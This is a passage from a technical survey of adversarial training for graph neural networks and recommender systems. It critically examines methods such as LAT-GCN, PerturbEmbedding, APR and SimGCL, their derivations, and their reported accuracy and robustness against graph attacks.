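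For the first step, the gradient with respect to ζ is

2 · Â² · ζ · W(2) · W(2)ᵀ

(The version printed in the paper has the matrices in an order that cannot be multiplied.) Multiplying by Â² averages each node's noise with its neighbours' noise twice, so the search tends to smooth out differences in noise between neighbouring nodes.

Maximising a convex function is generally difficult, and Jin and Zhang accept an approximate solution. On Cora, the search raised the average time per training epoch from 0.3 to 0.7 seconds on an eight-core processor. Running a graph attack at every step would take much longer. The exact formula would be faster than the search, because W(2) has only 16 rows and 7 columns on Cora and computing its largest singular value takes almost no time.

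R grows with the square of ε, so only the product γε² matters. Jin and Zhang therefore fixed γ at 0.1 and tuned ε. They do not report the norms of the hidden vectors, so it is unclear whether an ε of 0.1 is large or small relative to them.

### Does the noise stay near the real data?

Jin and Zhang quote Miyato and colleagues' warning that a perturbed embedding matches no word, and try to answer it for graphs. They rely on a 2019 paper by Stutz, Hein and Schiele on the data manifold, the small part of the space of possible inputs that realistic examples occupy. For example, random pixels almost never form a digit, so images of digits fill a tiny part of the space of all images. According to Jin and Zhang, Stutz and colleagues found that adversarial examples on the manifold can improve both accuracy and robustness, and that noise in hidden layers is more likely to stay on the manifold than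 noise in the raw input. Jin and Zhang conclude that perturbing H(1) produces "on-manifold" noise.

The idea has some appeal because fractional changes to the 1,433 word features of a Cora paper describe no real text, while H(1) summarises those features in 16 numbers. But the noise in LAT-GCN cannot follow the manifold, because the worst ζ depends only on W(2) and, for given weights, is the same whatever the papers' hidden vectors are.

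Nothing else in the method keeps the noise realistic either. The permitted noise can turn a zero in a hidden vector into a negative number, which no graph or features could produce because ReLU never outputs negative numbers. The worst noise also shifts the hidden vectors of all 2,708 papers in Cora by the same amount, whereas one new citation changes only those of the two papers it links and their neighbours, or about ten vectors if the two papers have the average four links each.

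In Jin and Zhang's one supporting experiment, on Cora with 10% of the papers used for training, test accuracy tended to rise as ε increased from 0 to 0.17 and then fell. They interpret the peak as the point beyond which noise leaves the manifold. An ordinary weight penalty would probably produce a similar curve, because a moderate penalty reduces overfitting and a strong one prevents the network from fitting the data. Accuracy also varied by only about one percentage point over the whole curve.

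### Can hidden noise stand in for changed links?

Even if the noise were realistic, it would represent only part of what happens when an attacker changes a link. A two-layer GCN uses Â twice, once to compute H(1) and once to average it. LAT-GCN perturbs H(1) but keeps Â fixed in the averaging step.

The two-node graph shows how much this can omit. Suppose the nodes have features 1 and 0 and the first layer's weight is 1. With the edge in place, both hidden values are ½ and both scores are ½w. Deleting the edge changes the hidden values to 1 and 0, which is noise of +½ on one node and −½ on the other. The penalty term is zero for this pattern. But the second layer loses the edge too, so the scores become w and 0. They would have stayed at ½w if the second layer had still averaged over the deleted edge.

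The pattern is less extreme in larger graphs, but it is common. Adding a link usually pulls the averages of its two nodes towards each other, and deleting a link lets them move apart. The worst-case noise in LAT-GCN instead moves both nodes in the same direction.

Researchers disagree about whether adding noise to vectors can replace changing links. Wang, Liu and Hsieh (2019), in *GraphDefense*, state that adversarial training on features is equivalent to adversarial training on edges for small perturbations, but an attacker adds or deletes whole links. In the two-node example, weakening the link by a tenth makes the scores differ by only about 0.003w, while deleting it makes them differ by w. Equivalence for small changes is therefore little evidence of equivalence for deletions.

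By contrast, Li and colleagues argue that training with noise on features or hidden vectors treats nodes as independent even when they are linked, and so may not protect against attacks on the graph's structure. This is only partly true of LAT-GCN, which gives each node its own noise budget but accounts for links through Â when it searches for the noise. They still identify a real weakness, because the budgets do not reflect which combinations of hidden vectors a change of links could produce.

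### Accuracy on unaltered graphs

Jin and Zhang compared LAT-GCN with the ordinary GCN and three variants. FastGCN and SGCN sample a node's neighbours to save computation, and SGC is a linear GCN without activation functions. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Model | Citeseer | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70.9 ± 0.5 | 81.4 ± 0.4 | 79.0 ± 0.4 |
| FastGCN | 68.8 ± 0.6 | 79.8 ± 0.3 | 77.4 ± 0.3 |
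| SGCN | 70.8 ± 0.1 | 81.7 ± 0.5 | 79.0 ± 0.4 |
| SGC | 71.9 ± 0.1 | 81.0 ± 0.0 | 78.9 ± 0.0 |
| LAT-GCN | 72.1 ± 0.4 | 82.3 ± 0.3 | 78.8 ± 0.7 |

LAT-GCN beat the GCN by 1.2 points on Citeseer and 0.9 on Cora, and was 0.2 points behind on PubMed. On Citeseer, the much simpler SGC came within 0.2 points of LAT-GCN.

The baselines may not have used the same data splits as LAT-GCN. Jin and Zhang say that each result comes from 20 random partitions into training and test papers, but the reported spread for SGC on Cora and PubMed is 0.0. Accuracy almost always varies when the training papers change, so these figures probably come from a single fixed split. A mismatch could raise or lower LAT-GCN's lead. Kipf and Welling's GCN scored 1.4 points lower on random splits of Cora than on the standard split, and 2.4 points lower on Citeseer. A similar difference for the baselines here would mean that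 the table understates LAT-GCN's gain.

A second experiment on Cora varied the share of papers used for training from 10% to 80%, with another 10% for validation. LAT-GCN was about as accurate as the GCN or more accurate at every training share. Unlike many defences, the penalty does not seem to reduce accuracy on clean graphs, but there is only weak evidence that it improves accuracy.

### Tests against Nettack

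LAT-GCN is the first method in this report whose developers tested it against an attack on the graph. Jin and Zhang chose 100 test papers from Cora at random and ran Nettack on each with budgets of 1 to 10 changes. In one version Nettack could change only links, and in the other it could change both links and features. The networks were already trained, so these were evasion attacks. Jin and Zhang set ε to 0.1.

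An attack succeeded if a network classified the paper correctly before the changes and incorrectly afterwards. Jin and Zhang divided the number of successes by the total of 100 papers, including those that the network had already misclassified. This scoring makes an inaccurate network look more robust, but it probably did not favour LAT-GCN, which was about as accurate as the GCN.

LAT-GCN had a clearly lower attack success rate than the GCN in both versions. Jin and Zhang also report lower rates on Citeseer, DBLP and a second version of Cora, with training shares from 10% to 80% and a budget equal to each target's number of links. They also attacked every paper in test sets of up to 20% of Cora, or about 540 papers. They show all these results only as curves. With 100 targets, a success rate of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, so small gaps between the curves could be due to chance.

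The main limitation is that Nettack does not attack LAT-GCN itself. It plans its changes on a surrogate, a simplified stand-in whose class scores are

Â² · X · W

The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the activation function, the same form as SGC. For each possible change, Nettack computes how far the surrogate's score for a wrong class would rise above its score for the correct one, and picks the change that makes this gap largest. Nettack doesn't use LAT-GCN's weights or any knowledge of the penalty, so its changes have to transfer from the surrogate to the real network. A lower success rate could therefore mean that LAT-GCN is less sensitive to changed links, or only that it differs more from the surrogate than the GCN does. An adaptive attack, which computes its changes on LAT-GCN directly, could distinguish these explanations.

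The formula for the penalty suggests that LAT-GCN could gain some robustness by spreading the network's sensitivity over several directions, because the penalty affects only the largest singular value of W(2). An attack that relied on the single most sensitive direction would then have less effect. Shrinking all of W(2) by half would not help, because it would halve every score and leave each predicted class the same, with or without an attack. Jin and Zhang did not measure the singular values before and after training, so this explanation for the robustness remains untested.

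The LAT-GCN paper compares its method only with undefended GCNs, on the stated grounds that none of the other variants was designed to resist attacks on structure. However, Li and colleagues list two defences that already existed, one from 2018 that randomly drops edges during training and one from 2019 that trains on graphs altered by edge PGD. Random edge dropping in particular would have been easy to include.

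### Hidden noise and explanations

In *Reliable Graph Neural Network Explanations Through Adversarial Training* (2021), Loveland, Hiszpanski and colleagues used noise in hidden layers for a different purpose. They hoped that adversarial training would make explanations of a network's predictions depend more on its trained weights. Chemists and other users want to know which atoms or links led to a prediction, but the usual explanation methods can give similar answers for a trained network and one with random weights, so those answers reveal little about what the network has learned.

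They trained two-layer GCNs with 64 hidden units on the ordinary loss plus the loss under worst-case noise. They computed the noise with the fast gradient sign method and added it either to the input features or to the hidden layer. Unlike LAT-GCN's penalty, this noise depends on the labels and the hidden vectors, so the experiment is closer to the original min-max form of hidden noise.

In the first task, the networks had to distinguish 402 explosives from 2,524 pharmaceuticals by their molecular graphs. Loveland and colleagues correlated the explanations from each trained network with those from random networks of the same design. A lower correlation means the explanation relies more on what the network learned. They tested vanilla gradients, which measure how strongly each atom's features affect the prediction, and GradCAM, which also uses gradients.

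| Noise during training | Correlation, vanilla gradients | Correlation, GradCAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| On input features | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| On the hidden layer | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Only noise on the input features helped, and it improved only the vanilla-gradient explanations. In a blind comparison of 50 molecules, a chemist preferred the vanilla-gradient explanations from adversarial training in 84.6% of choices. These explanations more often highlighted complete nitro groups, which are common in explosives. Loveland and colleagues suggest that noise in the hidden layer didn't help because it partly simulates changes to the graph's structure, while both explanation methods are based on node features.

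Their second task tests that suggestion. The GCN classified accounts in a 3,783-account Bitcoin network as trustworthy or not, and GNN-Explainer identified the transactions behind each prediction. These explanations concern links, so noise in the hidden layer should have improved them if it worked as a substitute for structural changes. For 50 accounts with known correct explanations, precision was about the same with noise on the features, noise in the hidden layer or no noise. Loveland and colleagues conclude that the noise should directly target the part of the graph that users want explained, and they propose looking for ways to perturb only the structure.

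## PerturbEmbedding: random and worst-case noise compared across hidden layers

LAT-GCN searches for the worst noise again in every round of training. PerturbEmbedding, a 2025 method by Yang and colleagues, instead trains a second network to produce the noise. They also argue that noise on edges, features and weights is a special case of noise on embeddings. In their comparison, noise from the second network improved accuracy about as much as random noise did.

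### Other places to add noise

By 2025, researchers had perturbed almost every part of a graph neural network, and several methods perturb node features. GraphAT (2019) searches for feature noise that makes a node's prediction differ from its neighbours'. Jin and colleagues describe it as an attempt to attack and then rebuild the smoothness of the graph. Batch virtual adversarial training (2019) uses feature noise to smooth a network's outputs and needs no labels. FLAG (2020) refines feature noise over several gradient steps and uses the result as extra training data.

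WT-AWP (weighted truncated adversarial weight perturbation) applies worst-case noise to a network's weights, much as sharpness-aware minimisation does. "Truncated" means that some layers get no noise. Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2024) report in *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks* that the research behind WT-AWP found that noise in every layer can ruin a model's ability to generalise.

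The spectral adversarial training of Li and colleagues approximates the graph's adjacency matrix by its largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, then adds noise to them. The perturbed matrix no longer describes an ordinary graph.

### How the generator works

Most of these methods compute noise from gradients, which Yang and colleagues consider too slow. Their generator is a network G with its own parameters β. It takes the hidden embeddings H and outputs noise of limited size:

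min over θ of max over β of L(H + G(H)), with ‖G(H)‖ ≤ δ

Here θ stands for the graph network's parameters and δ is the noise budget. Training updates the graph network several times, then the generator once, and repeats.

The generator keeps its parameters from one step to the next, so it doesn't start from scratch each time. But the same parameters must produce the noise for every node, and this noise may be less damaging than noise from a gradient step. Yang and colleagues did not measure how much either kind of noise raises the loss.

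The printed algorithm also contradicts the formula. It updates both networks by descending the loss, so the generator would learn to produce noise that helps the graph network. This is probably a misprint, but it makes the "adversarial" results harder to interpret.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues also built generators for features, edges and weights. The edge generator scores existing edges and deletes those with the highest scores, but it cannot add edges, as a real attacker could. They also tested random noise in all four places, an idea they took from research on recommendation.

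### Is all noise a kind of embedding noise?

The argument for a single framework starts from one layer of a GCN without its activation function, H = A · X · W. Writing d for a change, Yang and colleagues multiply out three cases:

- Edges: (A + dA) · X · W = A · X · W + dA · X · W
- Features: A · (X + dX) · W = A · X · W + A · dX · W
- Weights: A · X · (W + dW) = A · X · W + A · X · dW

In each case, the last term is a change in H, and adding it to H directly has the same effect as changing the edges, features or weights. Yang and colleagues call these three perturbations both "equivalent" to noise on embeddings and "special cases" of it. Only "special cases" is right, because most changes in H do not correspond to any change in the graph.

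The graph with two nodes and one edge again shows the difference. With features of 1 and 0 and a weight of 1, H is (½, ½), and the possible changes in H are:

| What changes | Resulting change in H |
|---|---|
| The edge, which can only be deleted | (½, −½) |
| The features, by any amounts a and b | ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) |
| The weight, by any amount d | (d/2, d/2) |
| H itself | any pair of numbers |

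Deleting the edge gives only one possible pair of hidden values, and feature or weight noise can only move both values by the same amount. Embedding noise can move them in any direction, so it can produce every change the other three can, as well as changes they cannot. Feature noise cannot reproduce the effect of deleting the edge.

The same is true of larger graphs, with one exception. On Cora, a hidden layer H with 16 units contains 43,328 numbers and the first weight matrix contains 22,928, so weight noise can span at most about half of H's dimensions. Edge changes can produce only a finite number of values of H. Feature noise can produce any value of H if Â is invertible, W has full rank, and the features may take fractional values.

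A limit on the size of embedding noise also does not correspond to a limit on changes to the features or edges. In the two-node graph, feature noise of (0.5, 0.5) raises both hidden values by 0.5, while feature noise of (0.5, −0.5) has the same length but no effect. Deleting the edge changes the hidden values by a vector of length 0.71. An embedding noise limit of 0.7 would exclude this change, and a limit of 0.71 would also allow noise of (0.5, 0.5), which no edge change can produce. Training against the worst embedding noise within a limit therefore differs from training against the worst change to the graph.

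As with LAT-GCN, noise in a single layer does not capture how an edge change affects later layers. Yang and colleagues describe their method as perturbing every hidden embedding, but in their experiments with GCNs and graph attention networks they perturbed only the first layer's output.

### Random noise against generator noise

Yang and colleagues tested three architectures: the GCN; the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour; and LINKX, which processes features and edges in separate networks before combining them. In LINKX, they perturbed every hidden layer.

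The seven datasets are the three citation networks and four graphs in which linked nodes often belong to different classes. Penn94 is a network of student friendships, used to predict gender. Chameleon and Squirrel contain Wikipedia pages grouped by traffic, and Film links actors who appear on the same page. The table shows mean accuracy in percent over five runs.

| Model and embedding noise | Penn94 | Chameleon | Squirrel | Film | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
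|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, none | 82.10 | 64.56 | 50.72 | 29.14 | 87.28 | 76.68 | 87.38 |
| GCN, random | 82.98 | 67.85 | 51.12 | 30.25 | 88.13 | 78.02 | 87.99 |
| GCN, generator | 82.72 | 68.51 | 56.52 | 29.38 | 87.81 | 78.63 | 87.90 |
| GAT, none | 81.32 | 68.99 | 61.92 | 28.88 | 87.57 | 75.46 | 87.04 |
| GAT, random | 82.28 | 71.49 | 62.86 | 29.99 | 88.01 | 77.05 | 87.57 |
| GAT, generator | 81.85 | 71.54 | 63.34 | 29.34 | 87.93 | 76.33 | 87.31 |
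| LINKX, none | 84.71 | 68.42 | 61.81 | 36.10 | 85.35 | 74.08 | 87.44 |
| LINKX, random | 85.42 | 71.18 | 63.73 | 37.47 | 86.00 | 74.37 | 88.22 |
| LINKX, generator | 84.93 | 71.32 | 63.32 | 37.75 | 86.36 | 74.70 | 88.42 |

Both kinds of noise scored higher than no noise in all 21 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 1.2 points for random noise and 1.4 for generator noise. Random noise did better in 11 combinations and generator noise in 10. The two differed by less than a point except for the GCN on Squirrel, where generator noise led by 5.4 points. Even with generator noise, that GCN scored more than five points below a GAT without noise.

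This near tie is surprising because worst-case noise clearly beat random noise in DeepWalk and in text. Graph neural networks may respond differently to noise, but the generator may also have failed to find very damaging noise. The noise budgets also matter, and Yang and colleagues do not report them. A run with ordinary gradient noise on the same hidden layers would have helped separate these explanations.

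Yang and colleagues suggest that noise helps by spreading embeddings more evenly, which preserves more information about the data. Their plots for Cora and Chameleon show a more even spread, but they did not test whether this causes the gain in accuracy. *AdvSynGNN* (2026), which uses a generator to alter the graph's structure, gives a theoretical argument that sufficiently varied noise has the same effect. But its plots also show more coherent clusters after training, and an even spread alone would not separate the classes.

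### Comparison with other kinds of noise

Yang and colleagues compared noise on embeddings, features, edges and weights in 42 settings, covering two kinds of noise, three architectures and seven datasets. By their count, embedding noise was best in 34. Six of the eight exceptions were with the GCN, where embedding noise was best in only 8 of 14 settings.

Most of the wins were tiny. In half of them, embedding noise led the next-best option by about 0.2 points or less, while accuracy often varied by a point or more between runs. If Cora's test set contains 20% of its papers, classifying one more paper correctly changes accuracy by 0.18 points. Embedding noise still won 34 of 42 settings, far more than would be expected by chance if the four options were equally good, although settings that share a dataset are not independent. The results suggest a small, fairly consistent advantage.

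Yang and colleagues also compared a GCN trained with PerturbEmbedding to GCNs trained with GraphAT, FLAG, WT-AWP and adversarial training on edges. PerturbEmbedding scored highest on five of the seven datasets. GraphAT, which the table seems to list as "VAT", scored highest on Cora (88.37%), and adversarial training on edges scored highest on Film (30.65%).

The comparison uses whichever of PerturbEmbedding's two noise types scored higher on each dataset. On Squirrel, this puts PerturbEmbedding 6.4 points ahead of FLAG, but with random noise the lead would be only 1.0 point. The competing methods also did suspiciously badly on some graphs. GraphAT reduced the GCN's accuracy on Squirrel from 50.72% to 27.91%, and it reached only 55.98% on Penn94, where random guessing would get 50%. These methods may be unsuited to graphs whose links join nodes of different classes, or they may have needed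 better tuning.

Yang and colleagues report that training on Cora was faster with PerturbEmbedding than with the other kinds of noise, and only slightly slower than training an ordinary GCN.

### Tests on altered graphs

To test robustness, Yang and colleagues first added up to 30% random edges to Citeseer and Chameleon. They report that GCNs and GATs trained with random noise did better than those trained without it. They then attacked Cora, Citeseer and Chameleon with Metattack and edge PGD, changing 5% of the edges (about 264 on Cora).

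They show the results of all these tests only as charts, and do not discuss in the text how the models fared under Metattack or edge PGD. They also describe no adaptive attack. Small differences between defences would be hard to interpret anyway, because Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* that tuning the attacked model can change the outcome considerably. For one attack on one type of network, the error rate differed by 15 points on average between tuned and untuned versions.

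There are more detailed results for NoisyGNN, an earlier defence by Ennadir and colleagues that adds random Gaussian noise to selected hidden layers. The noise remains when the trained network makes predictions, so its output is partly random. Suppose an attack moves a hidden vector by a distance s. With noise of variance β, the vectors before and after the attack become two overlapping Gaussian clouds, and the KL divergence between them is

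s² / (2β)

Doubling the variance therefore halves the difference that the attack makes. For a two-layer GCN, Ennadir and colleagues derive the upper bound

2 · ( ‖W(2)‖ · ‖W(1)‖ · ‖X‖ · ε )² / β

where ε limits the change to the adjacency matrix. The bound does not guarantee accuracy, however. A network whose output was almost entirely noise would satisfy it easily, and Ennadir and colleagues accept that β has to balance robustness against accuracy.

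After Metattack changed 5% of the edges in Cora, a GCN with this noise classified 81.2% of the papers correctly, compared with 78.9% for the best of four other defences. With 10% changed, the GCN with noise scored 74.5% and the best of the other defences scored 76.7%. The results table has no undefended GCN, so it does not show how much the noise contributed. A better test added the noise to GNNGuard, a defence that prunes suspicious edges. With 25% of the edges changed, this raised GNNGuard's accuracy from 69.5% to 72.4% on Cora and from 66.2% to 68.9% on Citeseer.

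### A formula for worst-case feature noise

A generator is not the only way to avoid searching for noise by gradients. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derive the worst feature noise exactly for a GCN without activation functions. If δ limits the length of all the noise taken together, node i should receive

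δ · √(cᵢ / C) · w

Here cᵢ is the node's number of links, including its link to itself, and C is the sum of these counts over all nodes. The vector w has length 1 and points in the direction that the network's combined weights stretch most. In the four-paper graph, the counts are 3, 3, 4 and 2. With δ = 1, papers 1 and 2 get noise of length 0.50, paper 3 gets 0.58 and paper 4 gets 0.41. The best-connected nodes get the most noise because all nodes share one budget, whereas LAT-GCN gives each node its own budget, so the worst noise is the same for every node.

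Mafi and colleagues use this formula in a training method called SepAT. At each step, the method adds the noise to the features, then subtracts it, and penalises any change in the network's output. They argue against directly penalising the largest singular value of the weights, as LAT-GCN essentially does, because smaller weights also shrink the gaps between class scores.

In tests with δ = 10, SepAT raised accuracy under attack from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 15.4% to 33.2% on Citeseer, while accuracy on clean data fell by 0.5 and 1.7 points. On PubMed, accuracy under attack rose only from 40.6% to 42.6%. The attack used the same formula as the training, which favours SepAT. Mafi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test adaptive attacks in other directions. The method also covers only features.

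### Adversarial prompting of pre-trained networks

Researchers have recently applied adversarial training to pretrained networks. Graph prompting adapts such a network to a new task without changing its weights. It usually does this by adding prompts, which are learned vectors that perturb the features or hidden embeddings to lower the loss.

Zhang, Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting*, combine prompts with worst-case noise. Their method, AGP, alternates between two steps:

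1. Projected gradient descent finds noise on the features and edges that raises the loss.
2. The prompts and a final classifier adjust to lower the loss on both the altered and the original graph, and to keep the two predictions similar.

A small network in each layer computes the prompts from the current embeddings. AGP trains only 2.6% as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues state a theorem that suitable prompts can cancel any noise exactly. A prompt on the input is enough for feature noise, because it can subtract the noise. Edge noise requires prompts in every layer, for the same reason that embedding noise in one layer cannot fully reproduce an edge change.

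The proof assumes that the layers are linear and that the adjacency matrix with self-loops is invertible. The second assumption can fail even in a graph with two nodes. If the nodes have features 1 and 0, are not linked, and each sum their own vector and their neighbours' vectors, their outputs are 1 and 0. If an attacker links them, both nodes compute the same sum whatever prompts they receive, so no prompt can make their outputs differ again.

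The experiments tested a five-layer network, pre-trained on two million molecules, on seven tasks such as predicting toxicity. When attacks changed only edges, AGP had an average AUC of 0.724, compared with 0.651 for the best of five other ways to adapt the network. When attacks changed both features and edges, the scores were 0.689 and 0.585.

None of the five other methods used adversarial training, so the results do not show whether the gain comes from the prompts or from training on noise. AGP was also trained on the same combined attack used to test it. The attacks could change a number of edges equal to 40% of a molecule's bonds, or about 15 in a typical molecule with 37 bonds. This would usually produce a different molecule, whose true toxicity might be different.

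In *GPromptShield*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) use rules to find nodes that have few links, differ from their neighbours or touch a suspicious edge, and give those nodes special prompts. They tested the method on citation networks. With five labeled papers per topic and 25% of Cora's edges changed by Metattack, it reached 62.5% accuracy, compared with 43.2% for the best ordinary prompting method on the same pre-trained network.

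A simpler variant did better, at 68.3%. It trains a classifier on the features alone, then uses that classifier's most confident predictions as extra labels for tuning the prompts. Song and colleagues also report good results against "adaptive" attacks, but other researchers designed these attacks to defeat four older defences, not GPromptShield.

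## Embedding noise in recommendation and contrastive learning

Worst-case noise on the embeddings improved DeepWalk and random noise did not, but the two performed about equally in PerturbEmbedding's node classification tests. Worst-case noise also clearly improves a standard recommender system. In SimGCL, however, which trains by comparing two noisy copies of each embedding, it does worse than either random noise or no noise.

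### Users and items as nodes

A recommender system starts from records of which users bought, watched or visited which items. These records form a bipartite graph whose nodes are users and items and whose edges each join a user to an item. The vectors that a recommender assigns to users and items are therefore node embeddings. The simplest model, matrix factorisation, keeps them in a lookup table, as DeepWalk does, and scores a user and an item by the dot product of their vectors. Recommendation is then a form of link prediction, in which the system ranks the items a user has no link to and shows the highest-ranked ones.

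A recommendation graph is easier to tamper with than a citation network because anyone can open an account and click on items. To promote a product, a seller can create fake users who "like" it.

### Adversarial Personalized Ranking

He, He and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*, trained matrix factorisation on worst-case noise a year before Dai and colleagues did the same with DeepWalk. They began with a standard loss called Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), which compares an item i that a user has chosen with an item j that the user has not:

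loss = −log sigmoid(p · qᵢ − p · qⱼ)

Here p is the user's vector, and qᵢ and qⱼ are the items' vectors. The loss falls as the chosen item's score rises above the other item's.

Suppose the user's embedding is p = (1, 0), the chosen item's is qᵢ = (0.6, 0.3) and the other item's is qⱼ = (0.2, 0.6). The items' scores are 0.6 and 0.2, and the loss is 0.513. With a noise budget of 0.2 for each vector, the fast gradient step moves the chosen item away from the user to (0.4, 0.3), the other item towards the user to (0.4, 0.6), and the user to (0.84, 0.12). The scores become 0.372 and 0.408, so the two items swap order, and the loss rises to 0.711.

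Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR) adds the loss under this noise to the ordinary loss, the same objective that Dai and colleagues later used. Xiangnan He and colleagues first trained without noise for 1,000 passes over the data, reasoning that noise helps only once a model begins to overfit. They chose the noise budget using separate validation data.

To measure ranking quality, they hid one interaction per user and computed NDCG, which is higher the nearer the hidden item is to the top of the user's list. They first added noise to an ordinary recommender after training. On Gowalla, a dataset of visits to places, noise of length 0.4 lowered NDCG by 21.2% in the worst-case direction and by 1.6% in a random direction. Worst-case noise of length 1 lowered it by 55.4%, although accuracy on the training pairs fell by only 5.1%.

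The table shows NDCG before and after training with APR, and how much of it each model lost under worst-case noise of length 0.5.

| Dataset | NDCG, BPR | NDCG, APR | Loss under noise, BPR | Loss under noise, APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.0420 | 0.0465 | 22.1% | 4.7% |
| Pinterest | 0.0886 | 0.0938 | 9.5% | 2.6% |
| Gowalla | 0.1878 | 0.2212 | 26.3% | 2.9% |

APR improved on BPR by an average of 11.2% across several measures. Another 1,000 training passes without noise helped little, so longer training does not explain the gain. APR also beat IRGAN, which trains matrix factorisation against a discriminator, by 5.9%, and a deeper neural recommender by 2.9%. The gains were smaller for short embeddings, which have less capacity to overfit.

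The improvement in robustness is harder to interpret because APR also made the embeddings longer, which weakens the effect of fixed-length noise. He and colleagues point out that longer vectors alone would not improve recommendations, so the gains in NDCG must have another cause. But longer vectors could account for part of the smaller drop in performance under noise. The researchers showed that worst-case noise damages a trained model more than random noise does, but they did not train a model on random noise, so we don't know how much of APR's benefit it would have provided.

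The same worst-case step is still in use under the name sharpness-aware minimisation. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Embedding Learning in Federated Recommendation* (2026) applies it to recommenders that learn from data spread over many users' devices.

### Noise computed in several steps

APR trains against a single gradient step. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues, 2020) tested it against noise built up over many steps. On listening records from LastFM, single-step noise lowered the NDCG of an APR model by 11%, and multi-step noise lowered it by about 58%. On film ratings from MovieLens, the losses were 9% and about 50%. Multi-step noise lowered the NDCG of ordinary matrix factorisation by 95% on LastFM.

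However, the single-step and multi-step noise probably differed in length. In the formulas of Anelli and colleagues, single-step noise has a total length of ε, whereas the multi-step method only limits each entry to between −ε and ε. Each step has a length of ε/4, so 25 steps can add up to more than six times ε. The paper reports that 25 steps with ε = 0.1 did about as much damage as one step with ε = 0.5. Those 25 steps have a combined length of at most 0.625, so the simplest explanation is that noise of similar length does similar damage.

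More recently, *Band Together* (2026) found only a small difference between single-step and multi-step noise. It studies recommenders that also use embeddings of item images and text, and adds noise to these embeddings to promote unpopular items. On one dataset, the average rate at which such items reached users' top 50 rose from 0.667% to 3.865% with single-step noise and to 4.111% with multi-step noise. Adversarial training made the recommenders considerably more resistant to both, with little effect on ordinary recommendations.

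Anelli and colleagues also found that APR, while ranking items more accurately, recommended a narrower selection of them. On LastFM, the top-10 lists of all users together contained 6,220 different items with ordinary training and 3,847 with APR. On MovieLens, the number fell from 2,247 to 1,486.

### Worst-case noise against fake users

Embedding noise is only a proxy for what attackers can do to a recommender. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested PamaCF, a version of APR, against poisoning attacks, which add fake users to the training data. PamaCF gives users with longer embeddings a larger noise budget, so a model cannot reduce the noise's effect simply by lengthening its embeddings. They report that PamaCF improved the underlying recommender by 13.84% on average and reduced the success rate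 of attacks by 44.92% compared with the best competing defence. This is direct evidence that training on embedding noise can help against changes to the graph itself.

Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. For a simplified recommender with one item, they prove that adversarial training reduces errors more in the next pass over the data than ordinary training does, with or without fake users. Their bounds on this reduction grow with the factor

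(1 + λ) / (1 − ηλε / ‖u‖)

where λ is the weight of the perturbed loss, η the learning rate and ‖u‖ the length of the user's vector. Without noise (ε = 0), the factor is still 1 + λ, because the objective then contains the ordinary loss 1 + λ times, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate. With λ = 1, η = 0.05, ε = 0.5 and a vector of length 1, the extra copy of the loss doubles the factor and the noise adds only 2.6%. The theorem therefore says little about the noise. The original gains of APR need a different explanation anyway, since He and colleagues used an optimiser, Adagrad, that largely cancels a constant factor in the loss.

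### Contrastive learning and the InfoNCE loss

Most users interact with only a tiny fraction of items, so recommenders have little data per user. Contrastive learning adds a training task that needs no further data. The model makes two altered versions, or "views", of every node and learns to give similar vectors to views of the same node and dissimilar vectors to views of different nodes.

The usual loss for this is InfoNCE. For node i, with views zᵢ′ and zᵢ″ scaled to length 1, it is

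loss = −log [ exp(zᵢ′ · zᵢ″ / τ) / sum over all nodes j in the batch of exp(zᵢ′ · zⱼ″ / τ) ]

The temperature τ, often 0.2, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar nodes. Suppose a batch has three nodes, and node 1's first view has a similarity of 0.9 to its own second view, 0.5 to node 2 and 0.1 to node 3. Dividing by 0.2 and taking exponentials gives 90.0, 12.2 and 1.6. The loss for node 1 is −log(90.0 / 103.8), or 0.143.

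The model can reduce this loss to 0.089 by making node 1's two views identical, or to 0.036 by pushing node 2 away until its similarity is also 0.1. In this example, separating different nodes matters more than matching the two views.

A common way to create views is to delete edges. SGL makes two copies of the graph, drops a random share of the edges from each, and computes embeddings on both. It uses LightGCN, a graph convolutional network for recommendation that has no weight matrices or activation functions. LightGCN takes each node's starting vector from a lookup table. Each layer then computes a node's new vector as a weighted sum of only its neighbours' vectors, and the final embedding is the mean of the node's starting vector and its vectors from all layers. SGL trains LightGCN on the BPR loss plus λ times the InfoNCE loss.

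### SimGCL: two noisy copies of each embedding

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Are Graph Augmentations Necessary?*, tested whether SGL needs to delete edges. They trained a version with two identical views, so each node's similarity to itself is always 1 and the loss can only push different nodes apart. On Yelp2018, its recall (the share of a user's hidden items that appear among 20 recommendations) was 0.0671, against 0.0675 with deleted edges and 0.0639 for LightGCN alone. Most of the benefit therefore came from the loss, and very little from altering the graph. A follow-up, *XSimGCL* (2022), repeats this conclusion.

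Their own method, SimGCL, leaves the graph intact and adds noise to the embeddings:

e′ = e + n′ and e″ = e + n″, with ‖n′‖ = ‖n″‖ = ε

For each view, the method draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every entry of e, gives it that entry's sign, and scales the resulting vector to length ε. If e is (0.6, −0.8), the draws are 0.4 and 0.3, and ε is 0.1, the noise is (0.08, −0.06) and the view is (0.68, −0.86). SimGCL adds fresh noise to the output of every LightGCN layer, so later layers also spread each node's noise to its neighbours.

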